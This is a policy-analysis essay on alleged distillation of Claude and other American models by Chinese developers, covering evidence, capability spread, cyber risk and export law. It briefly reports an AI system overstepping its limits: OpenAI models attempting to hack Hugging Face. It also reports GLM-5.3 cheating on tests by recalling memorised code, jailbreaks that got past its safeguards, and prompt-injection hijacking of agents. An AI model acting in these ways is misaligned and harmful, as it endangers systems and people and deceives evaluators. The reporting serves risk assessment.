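Experiments show that a student model can learn a good deal from a teacher model's text. It is much harder to establish which commercial models gained abilities from a competitor's model, and how much they gained. Nobody has trained versions of these models without the competitor's answers for comparison, so most of the public evidence is about whether a company collected such answers and trained on them.

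| Evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account logs | Who asked for answers, how many and about what | Whether the answers went into a released model |
| Admissions in papers or testimony | That a developer trained a particular model on a particular teacher | What the developer did with its other models |
| Output fingerprints | That one model's writing resembles another's in many small ways | Whether the resemblance came directly, through a third model or from web pages |
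| Shared quirks, such as giving the wrong name | That text mentioning another model probably reached the training data | How much text, and who put it there |
| Benchmark convergence | That one group of developers is catching up with another | Why |

An admission is better evidence of training than any log, but companies rarely make one about their main product.

### Account logs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the traffic came through resellers.

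Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same users on their own platforms. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers switch quickly to new models too, so this is weaker evidence than the match with its product plans.

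Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

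Other providers have described similar traffic. Just Security quotes OpenAI's disclosure that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically and used third-party routers to hide their origin. Google found more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper arguing for government action from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Google did not name a company.

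The counts depend on how a provider sorts its traffic. Anthropic says that resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary use. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. Such use can save a developer time without contributing training data.

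Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publicize its accusations. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead against Chinese competitors. The accusations help to explain how rivals caught up so cheaply, but investors could also infer from them that Anthropic's product can be copied. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports, and in its February post it cited the campaigns as a reason to keep them. These motives give little reason to doubt that the traffic existed. Anthropic's further claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models calls for more caution, because its logs don't show how the answers were used after they left its servers.

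### What developers have published

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported training smaller Qwen models on material written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper, partly from the delivery company Meituan, described using plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate programming agents.

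These papers name both teacher and student, so the training almost certainly took place. But they concern research models and narrow skills, and a developer that publishes such work may train its flagship model differently. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, concludes from Chinese papers that distillation has become "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. Papers can show that distillation is common, but showing that it is essential would require finding out how well the developers could do without it.

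American developers make similar admissions. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. If Kimi K2.5 gained some of its capabilities from Claude, Inkling probably did too, even though Thinking Machines needed no access to Claude.

### Models that write like Claude

Anyone who can read a model's output can look for traces of the models that taught it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked frontier models which company's model had written each text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the texts by the other eight companies' models. The three best detectors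 attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

A detector that doesn't recognise a new model might guess "Claude" because Claude is famous. Desai and colleagues checked for this by reading the detectors' explanations. For most open-weight models that the detectors mistook for Claude, the explanations cited few of Claude's distinguishing traits, which suggests guessing. For K3 and GLM-5.3, the explanations cited such traits, including dry wit, far more often than for earlier models from the same two companies. Fable 5.2 had also correctly recognised 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. So Moonshot's models probably did come to write more like Claude in 2026.

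Style can survive distillation even when the student starts from a different base model. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on GPT outputs, and its method attributed both students to GPT. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep their teachers' habitual sequences of parts of speech. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested attribution from text alone on students of R1 that other groups had trained further. It also examined when the method should not name a teacher, since the true one may not be among the candidates.

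But writing style and request logs sometimes point to different teachers. Desai and colleagues found that most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 resembled GPT's writing, although Anthropic had accused both companies of making many millions of requests to Claude. Those requests were mostly about coding, tool use and long agent tasks, whereas the test used stories, news and opinion. A company can use one teacher for prose and another for programming, so K3's Claude-like prose is weak evidence about where K3 learned to program.

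A resemblance also doesn't show how the influence arrived. K3 could have learned Claude's manner from Claude, from another model trained on Claude's outputs, or from web pages containing Claude's writing. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that candidate teachers may themselves be distilled from one another, and finds it quite difficult to tell from a finished model alone whether it was distilled. An earlier version of the same model makes this easier, because a tester can check which candidate's outputs the later version has shifted toward. This method suits updates to an existing model better than models trained from scratch.

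A model giving the wrong name is poor evidence that it was built on another company's model. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude under adversarial questioning. But Phi-4, which Microsoft openly built with GPT's help, did not get the highest score on the same test, apparently because Microsoft had cleaned up the data about the model's identity. Such tests can also raise false alarms. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as a model from the Chinese company Baidu when asked in Chinese. Chinese web text containing Baidu's name is a more likely explanation than Google having built Gemini on Baidu's model.

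### A steady distance behind

According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag since early 2025 has been too regular to be the result of independent innovation, and that it fits a cycle in which Chinese companies distil each new American model and release their own a few months later.

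China's Commerce Ministry draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lag. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it complains that American officials ignore how soon Chinese models follow American ones. A very short lag counts against heavy reliance on the newest American model, though not on earlier ones, because collecting answers, filtering them and training on them all take time.

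Neither side's inference is very strong, because many things could keep a follower a few months behind. Know-how also spreads through published methods and new hires, and other kinds of theft would spread it too. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

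The gap has not moved in step with the alleged campaigns either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank that favours a firm American response, measures the gap with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It widened to about 9 by November 2025, while, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale. By mid-2026 it was about 5 points, with Claude Fable 5 at roughly 163 and Kimi K3 at roughly 158. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing further in 2025, but the index can't show whether it did. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains.

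CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend limited computing power on the skills customers pay for.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He did not publish the information. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is true, extra computing power could also explain K3's performance, and its effect is hard to separate from that of distillation.

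The timing makes it doubtful that Fable contributed much to K3. Freifeld reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide in response. Moonshot released K3 five weeks later. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Developers use a teacher's answers mainly in early fine-tuning, then spend a long time on filtering, further training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot could still have used some Fable answers late in training.

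It is much more plausible that K3 learned from earlier Claude models. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, and the style evidence also points to Claude, though it can't identify a version. Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model behind only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI competes with Moonshot and would benefit from claiming that they were, so his caution deserves some weight.

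### Teachers that came after their students

The agencies' September 2026 advisory goes further than any company had. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of AI strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It also lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Readers can easily check that claim against those models' public release dates.

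| Period | American models on the list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
| January 2025 | None | R1 |
| February–May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updates of V3 (March) and R1 (May) |
| July–September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), experimental V3.2 (September) |
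| December 2025 | None | V3.2 |

Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI product. At least eight of the twelve models became public only after the original R1, so they can't have taught it. Three of them, GPT-5 and the last two Claude models, also came out after "mid-2025", when the agencies say the campaign ended.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies confused the original models with later updates that kept the same names. DeepSeek may well have used the eight models for those updates. But the original R1 surprised the industry in January 2025, and the list includes little besides GPT-4 and GPT-4o that could have been used for it. Neither of those models writes the long reasoning traces that R1 is known for. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, which did reason at length and whose reasoning OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of extracting.

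The list of Moonshot's alleged teachers is odd in a different way, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. None of this refutes the agencies' main finding, which may rest on intelligence they can't publish. But the agencies support the word "core" only with the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and the scale can be roughly checked.

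### From exchanges to tokens

Providers count exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. Suppose that each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, or perhaps three pages. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would then come to

28.8 million × 2,000 = 57.6 billion tokens

DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's total would be 0.39% of that, so it could not replace pretraining. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table gives figures for both assumptions.

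| Company | Exchanges with Claude | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000–25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 288–720 billion |

Even the highest figure is under 5% of V3's pretraining data, but post-training sets are far smaller than pretraining sets. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Tülu 3, an open collection from 2024, at about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning collection from 2025, at about 10 billion. Lambert's group used 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion. By the lower estimate, Alibaba collected about nine times as much text as R1's fine-tuning set and nearly three times as much as Olmo 3's.

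At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to only 0.3 billion tokens, or 0.002% of V3's pretraining data and about 5% of R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspects they were a small team's experiment. CNAS makes the amount look larger by dividing the exchanges of the first three companies evenly, and concludes that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". On Lambert's figures, an even share is about 8 to 21 times as large as that set, or roughly one order of magnitude, and DeepSeek's actual share was less than 1% of the exchanges.

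The estimates for the other companies may well be too high. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each new request, so thirty exchanges can be one task with much of its text counted many times. Part of every exchange is the customer's own prompt, and developers throw out many of the answers. But providers count only what they detect, and a few well-chosen examples can be worth more than many ordinary ones. Volume is therefore a reasonable test of whether distillation could have mattered in post-training. It could have mattered for Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. DeepSeek's use of Claude up to February 2026 probably did not matter much, though DeepSeek may have collected more from other providers.

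### What share of Chinese progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest, since the official's view supports tougher measures and the developers would like credit for their own work.

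Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that the distillation campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" how Chinese companies built world-class models. He pointed to engineering advances that the companies have published. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less computation, and Z.AI has adopted it. Moonshot designed another version that handles up to a million tokens of context, and built a model that runs on four-bit numbers. These advances are hard to attribute to distillation, but they mostly make models cheaper to train and run. A company could design an efficient model itself and still get much of the model's coding skill from Claude.

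CNAS makes the best case for a large effect. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep spending on distillation if it weren't worth the money, and that China has relatively few firms that supply expert-written training data, so developers have fewer alternatives. But the continued spending is evidence only that the benefit exceeds the cost, and the cost is low. At the price Fortune reports for Fable, $50 per million output tokens, 57.6 billion tokens would cost about $2.9 million, and 720 billion would cost $36 million. A company might pay that for a modest improvement, or to save a few months. The shortage of expert data is a better argument, but developers can also use open-weight teachers or reinforcement learning.

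Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a company moves into an area where it has no training pipeline of its own. His example is a research-level physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Elsewhere he expects distillation to become less important, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He accepts that Chinese companies have abused American APIs, but in *The distillation panic* he worries that new rules will end up restricting open-weight models. He builds such models himself, so he too has a stake in the rules.

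The Chinese government's position is less clear. Its Commerce Ministry says publicly that the accusations lack any evidence and that American companies have distilled Chinese models. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July 2026, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft.

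Some analysts who want strong measures don't claim that distillation has a large effect. Wildeford and Bearman recommend sanctions in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, but concede that how much capability these campaigns transfer is "unclear and disputed". Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models and some evidence that they benefit, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. Her view is the most defensible on the public evidence. The logs and style tests make it very likely that several Chinese companies trained on Claude's answers, and the volumes are large enough to have helped with coding and agent work. No published evidence supports calling distillation the core of their progress.

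CNAS estimates that building a Chinese model twice to measure the effect directly would cost an outsider hundreds of millions of dollars. A company such as Moonshot already has its base model and training data, so it could repeat just the post-training, leaving out the American models' answers. This would miss any effect on pretraining, but it would give a fair measure of what Claude had added. No company has published such a comparison.

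## Weighing the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

Several Chinese companies probably did learn some coding and agent skills from Claude, but that alone doesn't tell us how much danger the leak created. A student model can gain twenty points on spreadsheet tasks and hurt nobody except the teacher's owner. To get from leakage to risk, an analyst has to work out which capability moved, who now has it, how much sooner they have it than they would have had it anyway, and what still limits the harm they can do. Put crudely,

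extra harm = extra harm per month × months gained

where the monthly figure depends on the skill, on the people who have it and on the obstacles that remain.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a leak gives criminals a model that can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, three months before they could have downloaded an equally good one. They use it to attempt 50 more break-ins a month, and ordinary defences stop 30 of those. The leak then causes 20 × 3 = 60 extra successful break-ins. If an equally good model was already free to download, the leak gains them no time and causes no extra harm, however well the student model scores on tests.

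### A coding skill, an attack skill and a biology skill

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides real scores for a worked example. Z.ai is one of the six companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI measured the model's capabilities but not their source, so this example uses a hypothetical leak in which a teacher model raises GLM-5.2 to the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each test.

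| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |

The rise on PortBench would make GLM-5.2 a much better programming assistant. Z.ai's customers and anyone else able to run the weights would benefit, and nearly all of them would use the model to write ordinary software. OpenAI would lose some sales. The extra harm from each month of earlier access is close to zero, so the number of months distillation saved hardly matters.

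The rise on ExploitBench is about half as large but far more worrying, because criminals would want the capability it measures. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment services and weapons marketplaces, and expects hackers to supervise teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them. If the hackers run the model on their own computers, no provider can see their requests or close their accounts.

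GLM-5.2 scores only about four points below GPT-5.5 on science questions, so a teacher model could add little to its textbook knowledge. Many of the remaining obstacles to making a biological weapon are in the laboratory, where novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were right. The extra harm per month is probably small for now, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate because it consists of a small chance of a very large harm that, unlike a browser vulnerability, couldn't be fixed with a patch.

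This example treats the skills as separate, but a cyberattack consists largely of reading and writing code, so a model that gets better at programming will usually get somewhat better at hacking. Research published in 2026 also found that fine-tuning on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can make open models more capable of hazardous tasks. A provider that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still leak some dangerous skill.

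### How many months a leak is worth

The best public figures on timing come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, both on short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against a network. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If distillation explained all of the narrowing, it would have brought these skills to open models two or three months sooner. Its total effect could be larger, because companies were already distilling in 2025. It could also be much smaller, because AISI measured the lag and not its causes. Lags also differ between developers. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on general ability in April 2026.

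Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to show that attack skills leak less readily than other skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports its results on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall, which is a reasonable guess because Claude refuses many requests for help with attacks.

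If so, the protection didn't last long. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model able to do so. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as reported in the newspaper 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

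Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. It credits the whole improvement to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This is plausible because a program can check whether an attack works, so a developer can let a model practise attacks much as DeepSeek let one practise mathematics. Z.ai's account doesn't quite rule out a teacher model, since a stronger model could have written some of the environments. But if the account is roughly right, tighter control of American models' outputs would barely have delayed GLM-5.3's attack skills.

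The tests also leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but it started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model had partly remembered the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It would do worse on private software that it had never seen.

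Defenders can also use the lag to find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A leak that shortens the lag by two months leaves them two months less for that work, a loss that matters more the faster they are patching.

### Whether students keep their safeguards

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep a teacher's safeguards. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim by comparing open models that had learned reasoning from a stronger teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

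| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, with neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Stereotyped replies, with neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Personal data revealed, after examples that encourage it | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Refusals to judge harmless ethics questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Resistance to harmful requests | 80% | 20% |

In the distilled models, toxicity stayed near the baseline, stereotyping roughly doubled and privacy improved. The models also refused many ethics questions that they should have answered. Their resistance to harmful requests collapsed, which is the result that matters for weapons and cyberattacks.

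It is less clear that distillation caused the collapse. The comparison includes DeepSeek's small Qwen models, which DeepSeek made from base models rather than Qwen's instruction-tuned versions, so they may have lacked some of the safe behaviour before distillation. The comparison also doesn't include their teacher, R1. A student that complies with harmful requests might be copying R1 faithfully, whereas Anthropic's claim is about students of a teacher that refuses.

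Other kinds of reasoning training also raised toxicity, to 31.37% in models trained by reinforcement learning and to 41.93% in models that Kini and colleagues class as fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The latter group includes s1.1, which also learned from a stronger model's traces. Distillation would look considerably worse on toxicity if s1.1 and similar models counted as distilled. The common factor seems to be that developers trained for reasoning and did little to preserve anything else. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that capability is easier to copy than the controls around it, but offers no experiment.

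Tests of larger Chinese models suggest that a developer's own efforts make a big difference to a model's safety. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI tried to get around its refusals with publicly known tricks. It also resisted every publicly available hijacking attack, in which instructions hidden in an email or document turn an agent against its user. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones. The agencies accuse the developers of both GLM and DeepSeek of distilling American models, so distillation can't account for the difference.

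But GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack when the request didn't state a bad purpose, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen GLM-5.3's requests and monitor its work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude. Anthropic's comparison calls for some caution because the company sells a competing product, but Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its 13 scenarios.

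Once the weights are public, even good safeguards give limited protection. AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and that a developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies. The same is true of open-weight models trained without a teacher. But a company that distilled Claude and kept the result behind an API could screen every request as carefully as Anthropic does.

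### What military researchers have distilled

Many officials worry more about the Chinese military than about criminals. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers published between 2024 and 2026, several by researchers at military institutions. A team from a unit that may belong to the army's Rocket Force used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of the summaries. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Another group, at a university with roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

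The known cases add little to the risk. One involved summarising code, which is not a weapons capability. Its teacher, GPT-3.5, was far behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared in 2025, and a free model could have taught the same skill. The civilian paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that Reuters found used a stronger teacher, o1. The surveillance uses are more troubling in themselves, but most of them, including a system that identifies faces in crowds from street cameras, appear to rely on Chinese teacher models.

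Cheung argues that the papers show only the minimum, because Chinese journals take one or two years to publish and researchers have reasons to hide their best work. Both points are fair, but they show only that more advanced work could exist. The article's evidence also needs some care, because the references for the Claude classifier and two other papers appear to be mixed up. One paper that Cheung cites as an attempt to hide distillation is, judging by its title, about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. The article also concludes that distilling Western models is "not decisive", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that distillation is essential.

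The military could benefit more from public models than from its own small experiments. A military laboratory can download GLM-5.3 and adapt it without contacting an American company. If outputs from American models improved GLM-5.3, the military gained from them too, but so did everyone else who downloaded it.

### What people gain from distilled open models

The most obvious benefit is lower prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, and the comparable Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Criminals also benefit from lower prices, which is why security researchers were alarmed that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*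 (2026).

Users also gain independence from providers. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no data goes back to a provider and nobody can change or withdraw the model it relies on. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June, when the company switched off its newest models worldwide. Researchers also need weights for some safety work, such as examining a model's internal workings, which AISI's transparency team does. Even Cheung, who wants action against unauthorized distillation, considers ordinary distillation good for competition because it helps developers with fewer resources.

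Defenders use these models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, takes the episode as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. One incident can't establish that, but it shows why Z.ai says small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools as well. Anthropic's researchers also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

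The benefits of distillation should be measured against the same baseline as its harms. If distillation brought an open model forward by two months, it produced two months of cheaper software and two months of extra attacks. It is one-sided to blame distillation for every harm GLM-5.3 makes possible while giving it no credit for the benefits. It is equally one-sided to credit distillation with all the benefits of open models while arguing that the dangerous skills would have spread anyway.

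### Added risk or mere capability

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), which analyzes the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, distinguishes two ways governments can decide what to control. They can apply an added-risk test, which depends on whether a model would let an adversary do materially more than the tools already available allow, or a capability-based test, which depends only on whether the model has a sensitive ability.

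The best argument for the added-risk test is that controls do some harm even when they achieve nothing. If an adversary can download an equivalent model, restricting the American one hurts American companies and their foreign customers and denies the adversary very little. The test also keeps controls rare. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, and some of these abilities are also needed for defence, such as recognising security flaws in order to fix them.

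The best argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Proof that a model adds something new may arrive only after people have copied it. To apply the added-risk test, officials would also need deep, current knowledge of what every other model in the world can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have it. Checking whether one model can build an attack is much easier. The added-risk test also makes each release easier to justify than the last. Once one company has published a dangerous model, every later model of the same strength adds little, and a series of small additions can amount to a large one.

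The two tests can quickly start to give different results, as cyberattack skills show. In April 2026, both would have supported restricting Mythos Preview, since no other model could build complete attacks by itself. By September, GLM-5.3 was public, and the added-risk case for restricting a model of that strength was much weaker, though the capability-based case was unchanged.

Applying the added-risk test to a model's outputs means comparing the model as a teacher with a freely available one. Researchers have made such comparisons for school mathematics and everyday apps, but governments have not yet published one for attack skills. Officials who say they are applying the test to distillation are therefore largely guessing.

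The added-risk test suits coding and most cyber skills, where many people benefit, the lag is a matter of months, and defenders can repair much of the damage. The case for a capability-based test is strongest for a narrow set of biological skills, where a mistake could be irreversible and few legitimate customers would miss the answers a provider withheld.

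## Whether deemed-export rules cover model outputs

However a government decides which capabilities are dangerous, it needs a legal power to keep them from spreading. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to keep two of its models from every foreign national. Export law probably covers a model's weights and a small number of its answers, but it is poorly suited to controlling distillation, because nearly all the answers a student model learns from are harmless on their own.

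### What counts as an export

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and the technical data behind them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls* that lawmakers deliberately drafted the act broadly, partly with emerging technologies and China in mind.

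The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States, whether by ship or over the internet. They also include releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and "protected individuals" don't count as foreign persons, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*.

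The deemed-export rule covers only people in the United States. If a company in Beijing asks Claude a question and gets an answer, any export is an ordinary one. Either way, the law applies only if the recipient gets technology or software as the regulations define them.

The regulations cover information only if it is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item such as a machine or a program. The Commerce Control List sets out the items that can need a licence. Most of its technology entries control only technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance. In the regulations' example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. If methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400, only D and E are "required".

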